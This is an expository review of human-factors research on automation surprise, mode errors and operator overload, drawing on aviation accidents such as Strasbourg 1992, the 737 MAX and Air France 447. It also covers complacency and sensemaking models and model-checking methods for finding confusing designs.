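# Automation surprise and operator overload in time-critical decisions: the human-factors evidence

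## What automation surprise and operator overload are

Automation surprise occurs when an automated system acts, or fails to act, in a way its operator does not expect. An airliner's autopilot may fly past the point where the pilots expected it to start down, or climb through the altitude at which they expected it to level off. Operator overload occurs when understanding and correcting such an event takes more attention or time than the situation allows. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have examined both problems mainly in airline cockpits, and less often in control rooms, hospitals and other places where people oversee fast-moving processes. Most surprises are harmless, and Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* describes these as a nuisance that adds to the crew's work. Surprises become a major problem when the automation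 steers the aircraft outside its airspace or operating limits.

Both problems arise in supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals, a machine carries out the moment-to-moment actions, and the person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. A pilot flying by hand makes each correction and feels the result, whereas a pilot supervising an autopilot enters a heading or an altitude and then has to compare what the aircraft does with what it should be doing. That comparison takes effort and depends on the pilot's mental model, which is what the pilot believes about how the machine works and will behave. Workload is the demand of the tasks relative to the operator's available attention and time, so a check that is easy in cruise can be too much for a pilot in the last minutes of an approach.

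### From controller to monitor

Designers once divided work between people and machines by listing what each did better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) connects this practice with a 1951 report by Fitts and gives its later nickname, MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". By 1980 microprocessors had made it possible to automate much of what pilots did. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that the useful question had become whether a function should be automated at all. They accepted that machines control a process well from moment to moment and that people are poor at watching for rare faults, but doubted that this meant automation could remove human error.

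One of their cases shows why. A Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft, had a device that sensed a loss of engine power after takeoff and turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. It was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine in the rush. On a departure from Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on an engine that had lost no power. The crew then shut down the other engine, which was still driving the aircraft. The aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

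Wiener and Curry also asked whether a person who has only been monitoring needs a "warmup" period before taking over. They had in mind silent failures, which the automation does not announce. In one incident, the autopilot of a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic disconnected without the crew noticing, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered it. They suggested that reliability could make matters worse, because operators of very unreliable equipment expect trouble and get practice at handling it, while equipment that fails only occasionally seems dependable and leaves its operators unprepared.

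Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the same problem in chemical plants, power stations and similar industries. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the remaining tasks, mostly monitoring and emergency takeover, which nobody chose with human abilities in mind. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer was installed because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can.

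Taking over is harder still. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect like a beginner and then have to correct the new error. Yet the process has usually gone wrong by the time the operator is needed, so taking over requires more skill than normal work. Bainbridge also noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once lacks that knowledge. Researchers now describe this operator as "out of the loop", meaning that they monitor the process rather than control it and are slower to detect and correct problems as a result. Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and industrial practice and reported no new experiment, so the size of the effect remained an open question. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely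 need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, held that the problem was poor feedback from the machine to its operator, not the amount of automation. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, followed crews at two US airlines for three years as they flew the Boeing 757, then among the most computerised airliners. The pilots were mostly enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. The questions associated with that research have become the standard illustration of automation surprise. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, give an extended list, including "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

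### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a setting of a machine that determines how it interprets inputs and what it does next. Caps lock is a simple example, since the same key produces a different character depending on a setting the typist may have forgotten. An autopilot has many modes, including ones for holding an altitude, descending at a chosen rate, and following a stored route. A display called the mode annunciator shows which modes are active and which are armed, or waiting to take effect.

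A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the machine is in another. Woods and Sarter insist that such an error takes both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode. In an indirect mode change, the machine switches modes by its own logic, without a direct command to change. On the Airbus A320, for example, if an autopilot descent at a fixed rate pushes the speed too far above the limit for the wing flaps, the autopilot protects the aircraft by abandoning that rate and reverting to a different vertical mode. A pilot who does not know this rule, or has forgotten it, sees the aircraft stop following the selected descent rate even though nobody cancelled it.

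### The Strasbourg accident

On 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg at night, without sight of the ground. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people aboard. The captain had calculated that the approach required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. According to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft began its descent in the right place, but at 3,300 feet per minute.

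Pilots used the same knob and window on the autopilot panel to set either a flight path angle or a vertical speed. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "33", because it left off the last two digits of the speed. A push button some distance from the knob switched between the two modes.

The gap between the readings follows from trigonometry, since an aircraft's rate of descent is its forward speed multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. At 145 knots, a plausible speed for the end of an approach, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet per minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so at that angle it descends at roughly 850 feet per minute, about a quarter of 3,300. The Strasbourg aircraft was flying faster, at 180 to 190 knots. At that speed in still air, the intended angle would have produced a descent of some 1,050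 to 1,100 feet per minute, about a third of the actual rate. The investigators' own comparison figure was about 800.

The Strasbourg crash illustrates how a mode error can happen, although it is only a probable case of one. In *Direct Causes of the Accident*, its chapter of conclusions, the Commission of Investigation wrote that it could not establish the reason for the steep descent with any certainty. It rated as "quite probable" the explanation often given, that the pilots thought they were entering an angle while the autopilot was set for a rate. They would either have forgotten to change modes or have pressed an identical button nearby, which switched the altitude readout to metres. But the Commission gave the same rating to another explanation, in which the captain knew that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode and dialled "33" mechanically because it was the number from the briefing.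 It considered an equipment fault very improbable but did not rule it out. The US regulator's summary, the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, likewise calls the inadvertent choice of vertical speed mode "not conclusively established".

The investigators noted that the digits in the panel's window were about three times the size of the letters naming the mode. They also noted that an operator under pressure tends to skip preparatory steps, such as checking the mode, and go straight to the action that makes the aircraft descend. They judged confusion between the two values likely, particularly for a crew new to the aircraft type, but could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the layout and this accident, according to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism report.

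### Why crews find out late

Woods and Sarter drew on their own studies of pilots, together with surveys, incident reports and accident investigations, and concluded that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions meet:

- The machine acts on its own, without an immediately preceding instruction.
- The user's mental model has gaps about how the machine works in different situations.
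- The machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

This judgement draws on many kinds of evidence and doesn't quantify how much each condition adds. Not everyone explains surprise by gaps in a pilot's understanding. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) contrasts that kind of explanation with one based on how people make sense of events together with their equipment.

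The Strasbourg accident meets two of the conditions. The captain had about 160 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot about 60, and neither had flown an aircraft with electronic displays before. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism report cites an estimate that pilots need some 800 hours on a new-generation airliner before they clearly understand the extent and limits of their knowledge of it. Feedback was also weak, because the main flight display showed the selected heading, speed and altitude but not the selected rate or angle of descent. The remaining condition fits badly, because under either of the likelier explanations the autopilot did what the captain had just told it to, so surprise can evidently occur even when not all three conditions are present.

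The display nonetheless showed the pilots that something was wrong. The vertical speed reading was amber for about the last 40 seconds. But the display lacked observability, a term for how little mental work people need to understand what a system displays. On the A320, the vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, and beyond that a pilot had to read and decode two small digits. Transparency is a broader, related term for how much a system shows of its state, its reasons and its expected next actions.

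Situation awareness describes the same problem from the operator's side. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, treats attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Understanding and projection both depend on perception. At Strasbourg, a pilot would have had to perceive the digits, understand that they meant a descent several times too fast, and project that the aircraft would reach high ground well before the runway.

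Woods and Sarter found that crews generally notice a mismatch when the aircraft does something odd, not from the displays that report the automation's state. This leaves less time to recover, because the error takes effect before the aircraft visibly departs from its intended path. The Strasbourg timings give a rough estimate of the time lost. The descent began 58 seconds before impact. For the first 26 seconds, the aircraft was still on or above the correct slope, so a crew relying on its position alone would have had no sign of trouble until 32 seconds were left. At the speed it was flying, the aircraft then sank nearly 40 feet further below the intended path every second. In those 32 seconds, the pilots would have had to notice the deviation, decide whether to trust the autopilot, and pull up.

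### How surprise and overload meet

The Strasbourg pilots had changed their plan late, after ambiguous exchanges with the controller, and radar guidance had left them badly placed to line up with the approach. They had about a minute to correct the turn, lower the flaps and landing gear, and start down. During that minute they talked mostly about the aircraft's sideways position and configuration, and hardly at all about its descent. People tend to handle unusual tasks one at a time. Wiener and Curry had described this pattern twelve years earlier, when they observed that pilots working on a difficult turn onto course often stop attending to airspeed.

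Woods and Sarter generalise the point as an escalation principle. The further a situation departs from the ordinary and the faster it moves, the more monitoring, communication and thought it demands. If the automation is laborious to operate, it adds that work when the operator is already busiest. Wiener called such equipment clumsy automation. Overload makes surprise more likely because it leaves less time for the checks that would catch a wrong setting. Surprise then adds to the load, since the crew must work out what the machine is doing while still flying the aircraft. Extra warnings do not necessarily help. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747, and pointed out that a single fault could trigger many of them. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them.

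Surprise also differs from startle, which is a fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus. A loud bang can startle a pilot who understands at once what caused it. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, and it can build up without any sudden stimulus. Nothing in the Strasbourg record suggests that the pilots were startled, and they may never have been surprised either. With 28 seconds left, the captain saw the speed rising and extended the airbrakes, but did not ask why it was rising.

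The investigators considered whether this was a sign of saturation, but thought it much more probable that the captain had almost total confidence in the autopilot. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism report treats saturation and excessive trust as opposite hazards of supervising a machine. An operator who trusts the machine too little runs out of attention by checking it constantly, while one who trusts it too much misses errors by checking too seldom. Supervision requires some trust because nobody can watch every process all the time.

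## Models of how operators lose track and run out of time

Psychologists have offered two rival explanations of how a competent operator loses track of an automated system: the operator trusts the system and so checks it less, or misinterprets it because people tend to look for what they expect to see. Neither explanation accounts for time, although recovery also depends on how fast work arrives and how long each step takes. Computer scientists have developed ways to search a machine's design for points where a reasonable user would misunderstand it.

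### Complacency and biased attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on two failings that researchers had usually treated separately. Complacency is, roughly, checking an automated system less than necessary. Automation bias is accepting a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing the information oneself. Their model explains both as effects of attention.

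*Models of Automation Surprise* describes the model as a loop. An operator trusts the automation too much and pays less attention to it. Situation awareness declines, but usually nothing bad happens, because the automation is working. Each uneventful period seems to confirm that the missed checks were unnecessary, so the operator becomes more likely to skip them. In the model, this is "learned carelessness", and it may be partly unconscious. Contradictory feedback, such as a visible failure, interrupts the loop, and even a single instance may reduce trust considerably.

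Workload also contributes to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Such complacency need not be laziness, because a busy operator has to take time from some task, and monitoring a system that has never failed is the obvious choice.

The main difficulty with the model is that it assumes there is a standard for how much an operator should check. Nobody can watch everything, so some reduction in checking is correct, and calling an operator complacent requires knowing how much would have been right. Where nobody has worked that out, "complacent" may mean little more than that the operator missed something. *Models of Automation Surprise* goes further and treats complacency as a label that blames the operator and explains nothing. That seems too strong for laboratory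 tasks, where an experimenter can set the failure rate and record how often people look, but it is a fairer warning about accident reports.

### Fitting events to a frame

Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) describe attention differently in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*. In their model, a crew always has a frame, a working explanation that connects what the pilots have seen and shapes what they expect next. The frame guides where they look and what they do. Their actions and outside events then change the situation, producing new information that may not fit the frame. Surprise occurs when someone notices the mismatch. Each pilot goes through this cycle, and the two keep their frames roughly consistent by talking.

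Rankin and colleagues' model combines a control model by Hollnagel and Woods with a theory by Klein and colleagues. The cycle of events, frame and action comes from the control model, and the account of how people question and change a frame comes from the theory. Rankin and colleagues wanted to explain how pilots reach situation awareness. They think that talk of "losing" it neglects how expectations guide the search for information.

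In interviews about what crews do after a mismatch, 20 airline pilots described 48 surprises. Some crews kept their frame, or existing understanding of the situation. In one case, pilots of a Boeing 737 forgot to switch on the second autopilot for an approach. When they broke off the landing, the single active autopilot disconnected, because this aircraft needs both for an automatic climb away. The autopilot had earlier trimmed the aircraft nose-up, so the nose rose as it would have under autopilot control, and the pilots thought the autopilot was flying when neither it nor they were.

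More often, a mismatch leads a crew to question the frame. They may then elaborate it by fitting the new fact into their existing explanation, which can go badly wrong. In one case, a first officer who was alone in the cockpit for a few minutes saw a fuel imbalance warning and found a difference of 600 kilograms between the wing tanks. He or she concluded that fuel was leaking, and the captain agreed to return. They worked through the leak checklist, looking for evidence to support their view, and shut down a healthy engine. The real fault was a damaged cross-feed valve, which is in the pipework connecting the two sides of the fuel system. The crew never noticed that one tank still held as much fuel as it had before takeoff.

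If the crew cannot adjust their current explanation to fit what they observe, they compare alternatives and switch to one that fits. Sometimes they have only seconds to do so. In one case, a captain new to his aircraft meant to disconnect the automatic throttle but pressed the go-around button, which commands a full-power climb. By the time he had switched off the automation, the aircraft had gained 600 to 700 feet. The first officer recalled needing some time to replace the mental picture of an automatic approach with that of a manual climb.

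In other cases, the crew finds no explanation that fits. One crew in descent received a warning that the airspeed sensors disagreed, although all the airspeed displays matched. A failure message from the wind shear system followed, and then the automatic throttle added power and the aircraft began to climb. After three or four minutes of confusion, the captain stopped trying to explain the events, disconnected the automation and flew by hand, which was a task the crew knew how to do. Rankin and colleagues call this abandoning the search for a frame, and they added it, along with rapid switching, to the list of activities in the earlier theory.

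The pilots disagreed about when to take over from the automation. Some would do so as soon as it became confusing, but several thought leaving it on was often better because it kept the workload down. Pilots also tried to prevent surprises by "staying ahead of the aircraft", which meant watching trends and predicting where they would lead, but they get little practice at this because aircraft are reliable.

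These interviews show how pilots reason better than they show how common each response is. Fourteen of the 20 volunteers were instructors or examiners, and all of them were recalling events in which they might have wanted to appear competent. Rankin and colleagues treated the accounts as approximate and drew no quantitative conclusions. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues have since extended the approach into a multi-layer control model in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*.

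### Where the two models disagree

The complacency model does not easily explain the fuel-leak crew. Both pilots were attentive and working hard, but they looked in the wrong place because of how they had explained the problem to themselves. The Strasbourg captain, who extended the airbrakes without asking why the speed was rising, fits the model more easily, provided the investigators were right about his confidence in the autopilot.

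*Models of Automation Surprise* derives predictions from each model that differ enough to test:

| | Complacency model | Sensemaking model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after a surprise | May fall considerably, even after one failure | Need not fall, because the operator can revise the explanation instead |
| Detection | An alert or a colleague is likely to reveal the problem | The operator notices once the mismatch is large enough |
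| Main cause | Too much trust and poor situation awareness | Too little knowledge of how the automation behaves in the circumstances |
| Remedy | Make users more resistant to complacency and bias | Prepare crews for ambiguous and conflicting information |

The prediction about trust follows fairly directly from each model, but the prediction about detection follows less directly. The complacency model explains why people stop looking at their instruments, but a pilot who has stopped looking can still feel the aircraft pitch up. A survey of Dutch airline pilots that tested these predictions therefore bears more heavily on some than on others. Both models are also consistent with the finding that people sometimes look straight at a display without taking in what it shows, so that finding doesn't help choose between them.

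The complacency and sensemaking accounts are compatible, since they mostly describe different moments. Complacency may explain why a crew was not looking when the automation changed, and sensemaking may explain what the crew did once they noticed something. Choosing between the accounts matters more for remedies. If overtrust is the main problem, training should build the habit of checking the automation, and better alerts should help. Rankin and colleagues would instead expose pilots to unexpected situations in training, so that they practise spotting the cues that should make them rethink what is happening.

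Evidence that such training works is limited so far. In *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, Mohrmann and Field (2026) found that their intervention increased behaviour related to managing contingencies. Better performance correlated with several of the behaviours they had predicted, including efficient use of time before starting on the problem, but these correlations were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

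### Clumsy automation and the growing backlog

Both psychological models mainly describe how operators use their attention, whereas Wiener's idea of clumsy automation concerns how much attention a situation demands. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener observed that automated cockpits require less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. The reduction in physical work and the added mental work can come at different times. A crew in cruise can easily spare a minute to program a route, but may not have a minute to reprogram it if a controller changes the runway shortly before landing.

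According to the escalation principle, people use the interface most heavily when things are going wrong, so the burden tends to fall at the wrong time. *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) examines this escalation and contrasts the promise that new technology will help its users with the mixed results that researchers observe.

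Woods and Sarter use the phrase "going sour" for accidents in which a minor, recoverable event grows through a series of misjudgements and miscommunications. They consider such accidents rare because skilled people usually stop the progression, and their skill fails only when several unfavourable circumstances coincide.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly an operator can fall behind. Suppose that ten alarms arrive every minute and that each takes ten seconds to read, understand and deal with. That creates 100 seconds of work per minute. An operator who never pauses can clear six alarms in that time, so the backlog grows by four a minute:

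*backlog growth = arrival rate − clearing rate = 10 − 6 = 4 alarms per minute*

After five minutes, 20 alarms are waiting, and the operator would need 200 seconds to clear them even if no more arrived. If the operator takes them in order, a new alarm waits those 200 seconds before anyone looks at it, however urgent it is.

Suppose a clumsy interface adds five seconds to the handling of each alarm, perhaps because the operator has to call up another screen. At two alarms a minute, this adds ten seconds of work a minute, which the operator may hardly notice. At ten alarms a minute, it adds 50 seconds. The operator can then clear only four alarms a minute, so the backlog grows by six a minute. Someone who tested the interface only in quiet conditions could easily miss the problem.

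Even an average of six alarms a minute would not be safe in the original example. The operator would keep up only if the alarms arrived evenly, and alarms with a common cause tend to arrive together. Real operators, however, skip, silence and group alarms rather than handling them as a simple queue, and one repair may clear many at once. But each shortcut requires judging what is safe to ignore, which is hard for an operator whom the system has just surprised.

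### The time margin

Whether a delay matters depends on how long the situation allows. The time margin is the time left over after a complete recovery:

*time margin = time available − (time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act + time for the action to take effect)*

If the margin is negative, the recovery comes too late even when the operator does everything right. For example, a deviation might become dangerous after 60 seconds (the numbers are again invented). If detection takes 20 seconds, diagnosis 15, action 5 and the system's response 10, the margin is 10 seconds. If the operator has to deal with three other alarms, at 10 seconds each, before reaching the crucial one, the margin falls to minus 20 seconds.

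The two psychological models explain delays in different parts of this sum. Complacency mainly delays detection. An operator who checks a display every 60 seconds will find a silent change after 30 seconds on average and 60 at worst, if every check reveals it. Doubling the interval doubles both figures. A wrong frame mainly delays diagnosis. The crew with the contradictory airspeed warning had time for several minutes of confusion because they were descending in good weather, but would not have had it just before touchdown.

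The steps do not have to happen in strict order. A crew can stop looking for an explanation and act before it has finished diagnosing the problem, skipping what may be the slowest step in the sum. But the pilots then have to fly by hand without knowing what has failed, and Rankin and colleagues note that this makes them more likely to fall behind later. The formula also treats the available time as fixed, although a wrong action can shorten it.

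### Searching a design for surprises

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed describing both the machine and the operator's mental model as state machines. A state machine has a set of possible states, a starting state, and rules for how each input changes the state. A push-button light switch, for example, has two states, on and off, and one input. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, presented the same idea at an avionics conference.

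The method feeds the same inputs to both descriptions and looks for a point where they disagree. Let the machine start in state *s*₀ and the mental model in state *q*₀. The analyst specifies which pairs of states (*s*, *q*) count as agreement. A surprise is possible if some sequence of inputs leads from (*s*₀, *q*₀) to a pair that does not agree. If the machine has *m* states and the mental model has *n*, there are at most *m* × *n* pairs, so a computer can try every input from every pair it reaches and be certain to finish. Computer scientists call this exhaustive search model checking. When the program finds a disagreement, it prints the steps that led there.

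Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of two related airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after abandoning a landing, then received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot panel. This armed altitude capture, the function that limits a climb to the selected altitude. He chose a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that holds a chosen airspeed during the climb.

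Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to begin levelling off. The autopilot automatically switched to a separate capture mode, which flies a smooth curve onto the new altitude, and this disarmed the altitude capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode. Because the capture function was already disarmed, nothing now limited the climb. The captain noticed as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet and said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The function had armed and then disarmed itself. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

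The captain had little time to recover. At 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft would have climbed about 100 feet in those three seconds, leaving it about 900 feet below the assigned altitude. Climbing that distance at 4,000 feet per minute takes 13.5 seconds, or somewhat longer if the climb steepened gradually. The captain did not detect the problem until this time had passed, so he acted, and the aircraft responded, above the assigned altitude. According to Rushby, the only sign that the autopilot had entered this vulnerable condition was that the letters "ALT" disappeared from one window of the mode annunciator.

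For the mental model, Rushby assumed that the pilot holds two plausible beliefs. The first is that the climb mode determines how the aircraft climbs, while altitude capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The second is that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. These beliefs leave out the separate capture mode. A useful mental model omits details that the operator does not need, so this omission is not necessarily a defect. The search tests whether the pilot needs to know about the capture mode.

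The computer model tracks three things: which of four modes is active, whether capture is armed, and whether the pilot expects a limit to the climb. The machine and the mental model agree when the following holds:

*pilot expects a level-off = (capture is armed OR the capture mode is active)*

On a desktop computer of the time, the program found a violation in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | Active mode | Capture armed? | Autopilot set to level off? | Pilot expects a level-off? |
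|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

Apart from the captain's brief use of the airspeed mode, which makes no difference to the result, this is what happened in the simulator.

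### Repairs that created new surprises

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by hand. They wrote a formal description of the autopilot and inspected it for features that tend to cause errors, including indirect mode changes. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude and entered altitude hold. When Rushby put this repair into his model, the program found a new disagreement. A pilot who armed capture and then used altitude hold to pause the climb would still expect the climb to have a limit after resuming it. But altitude hold now disarmed capture, so the aircraft would climb with no limit.

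Rushby changed the rule so that altitude hold only suspended the capture. The program then found a problem with the capture button. A second press was supposed to cancel the capture, but if the aircraft had already begun to level off, it would continue anyway. He therefore made the autopilot ignore the button during that phase, and the assumed pilot now had to know that the button did nothing at that point. After this change, the program found no disagreement in any of the seven combinations of mode, setting and expectation that the final design could reach, out of 16 conceivable ones.

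Leveson and Palmer warned that their repair might conflict with other design goals, so they did not present it as final. Still, the example shows that a sensible change can easily create another surprise, even in a system small enough to describe on a page.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment. The program found many disagreements. He then added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. No action by the pilot then led to a surprise, so good feedback can, in principle, replace memory. But this result depends on the pilot looking at the light every time, which the complacency model gives reason to doubt. Rushby acknowledged that his approach does not cover excessive demands on attention or difficulty in recalling the right mental model.

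A search like this can prove that a surprise is possible in the design as described, and it gives the exact steps that lead to it. Simulator tests with pilots can cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences. But the search cannot show how often a surprise will happen, because the model contains no probabilities and does not distinguish a sequence that occurs every day from one that occurs once in a million flights. For example, Rushby's analysis does not indicate how unusual it was for the captain to turn the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed.

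The result also depends on how accurate the descriptions are. Rushby's model allows some physically impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before approaching it. If this looser model contains no disagreement, a stricter one will not either, but any disagreement it does contain may be spurious. Rushby also wrote that he did not know whether his description matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot, since he intended only to explain the method.

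Rushby also did not measure what pilots believed. He argued that a plausible mental model is enough for finding error-prone designs, and in this case the captain's remark suggests that the captain expected capture to remain armed. The argument is weaker for complicated systems, where pilots may hold different beliefs and an analyst may choose the wrong one. Rushby suggested that if even the simplest mental model that can track a machine's behavior needs many states, people may not be able to operate the machine reliably. He did not test this against measurements of workload. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined the exhaustive search with a simulation that plays out over time.

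### When the display cannot settle what happens next

Some designs can surprise even an operator with a perfect mental model. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an example from Degani's own driving. On a rainy night he set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, and the car had no indicator for it. He lifted his foot on a sloping exit ramp, expecting to coast down to a slow turn. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

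Andre and Degani analysed the cruise control system with statecharts, which are state machines with nested states. In one state, the cruise control is on but has no speed to hold. In another, it has a set speed, which the driver is overriding with the accelerator. The controls look identical in both. If the driver releases the accelerator, the car keeps slowing in the first state but resumes the set speed in the second. A driver who knows all the rules but has forgotten the earlier steps cannot tell which will happen.

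Andre and Degani call such a system non-deterministic, although the machine follows fixed rules. An analyst can find the problem by looking for two states that produce the same display but respond differently to the same input. Degani later worked on a related method with Michael Heymann. Rushby cites their description of an autopilot then in use whose operator could not accurately predict the consequences of certain actions.

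Training pilots in how the MD-88's capture mode works might help them avoid the surprise that Rushby's program found. Training helps much less when two states of a machine look the same, because the operator then has to remember how the machine got there and may forget.

*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, found a similar ambiguity in the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes involving its MCAS flight-control software. Several automatic systems can push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. If the autopilot does this by mistake, the pilot can pull back on the control column, which triggers a switch that stops the movement. But Boeing designed MCAS to act while the pilot was pulling back, so the aircraft disables that switch whenever MCAS is active. Pulling back therefore stops the stabiliser when the autopilot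 is moving it but not when MCAS is, and the pilot may not know which system is responsible.

Barshi and colleagues did this analysis after the accidents, so they knew which small part of the aircraft to model. Finding the same flaw among all the functions of a new airliner would be much harder. They argue that designers could nevertheless apply the method during development, and then resolve such conflicts with a clear mode display, an alert or better information for crews. For the 737 MAX, the designers' model would have had to include what a pilot expects to happen when pulling back on the column.

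## Aircraft accident investigations

Flight recorders log events to the second, so investigators can often establish how long a crew had to respond and how they used that time, but they are much less certain about what the pilots believed. The fullest records of surprise and overload come from an Airbus that lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic in 2009 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft whose software repeatedly pushed the nose down in 2018 and 2019.

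### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic at night, killing all 228 people aboard. Searchers took almost two years to recover the flight recorders. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the less experienced of two co-pilots was flying at 35,000 feet with the autopilot on. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. When the measured speeds stopped agreeing, the autopilot and the automatic throttle disconnected.

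The flight control computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules the computers use to convert a pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Alternate law lacks this protection, so after this indirect mode change, a sustained pull on the stick could stall the aircraft.

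The BEA reconstructed the following sequence:

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | An alarm announces the disconnection. The pilot flying takes control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot calls out the loss of the speed readings, then alternate law |
| 13–20 s | He reads out failure messages in a disorganised way |
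| 31 s | The left speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling up |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. Within seconds, the stall warning stops |
| About 2 min 10 s | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The autopilot disconnection alarm was far more noticeable than the faulty speed readings, so the crew knew that the autopilot had disconnected but not why. The BEA considered it normal for any crew to be surprised at this point. It attributed the force of the first pull on the stick to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

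The investigators found it harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling. They listed five possible explanations but did not choose between them. These included attention fixed on the aircraft's rolling, an earlier wish to climb above the clouds, and saturation of the mental resources he needed to make sense of the situation.

The failure messages gave the crew little help. A monitoring function designed to detect blocked probes had caused the computers to change control law, but the message display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle. No message indicated that the airspeed was unreliable. One gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger and would have given a pilot who believed this a reason to raise the nose. The crew had practised for unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but in a simulator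 exercise without failure messages, and neither co-pilot called for the procedure.

The pilots also had other alerts to attend to. A tone signalling that the aircraft had left its assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. One pilot pressed a lit amber button next to the unlit one that would have silenced it. The BEA could not tell whether he was trying to silence the tone or reacting to the light.

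Another indirect mode change affected the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot which way to steer. The bars vanished when the speed readings failed and later returned by themselves. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, they reappeared in a mode that commanded a climb of 1,400 feet per minute instead of level flight. Only the mode annunciator showed this change, and neither pilot called it out. The BEA thought the bars probably influenced the pilot flying, who may have believed they were guiding him back to his cruising level.

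The stall warning became misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and without a valid reading the warning could not sound. It therefore stopped after 54 seconds, when the aircraft was deeply stalled and descending at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he apparently responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped again.

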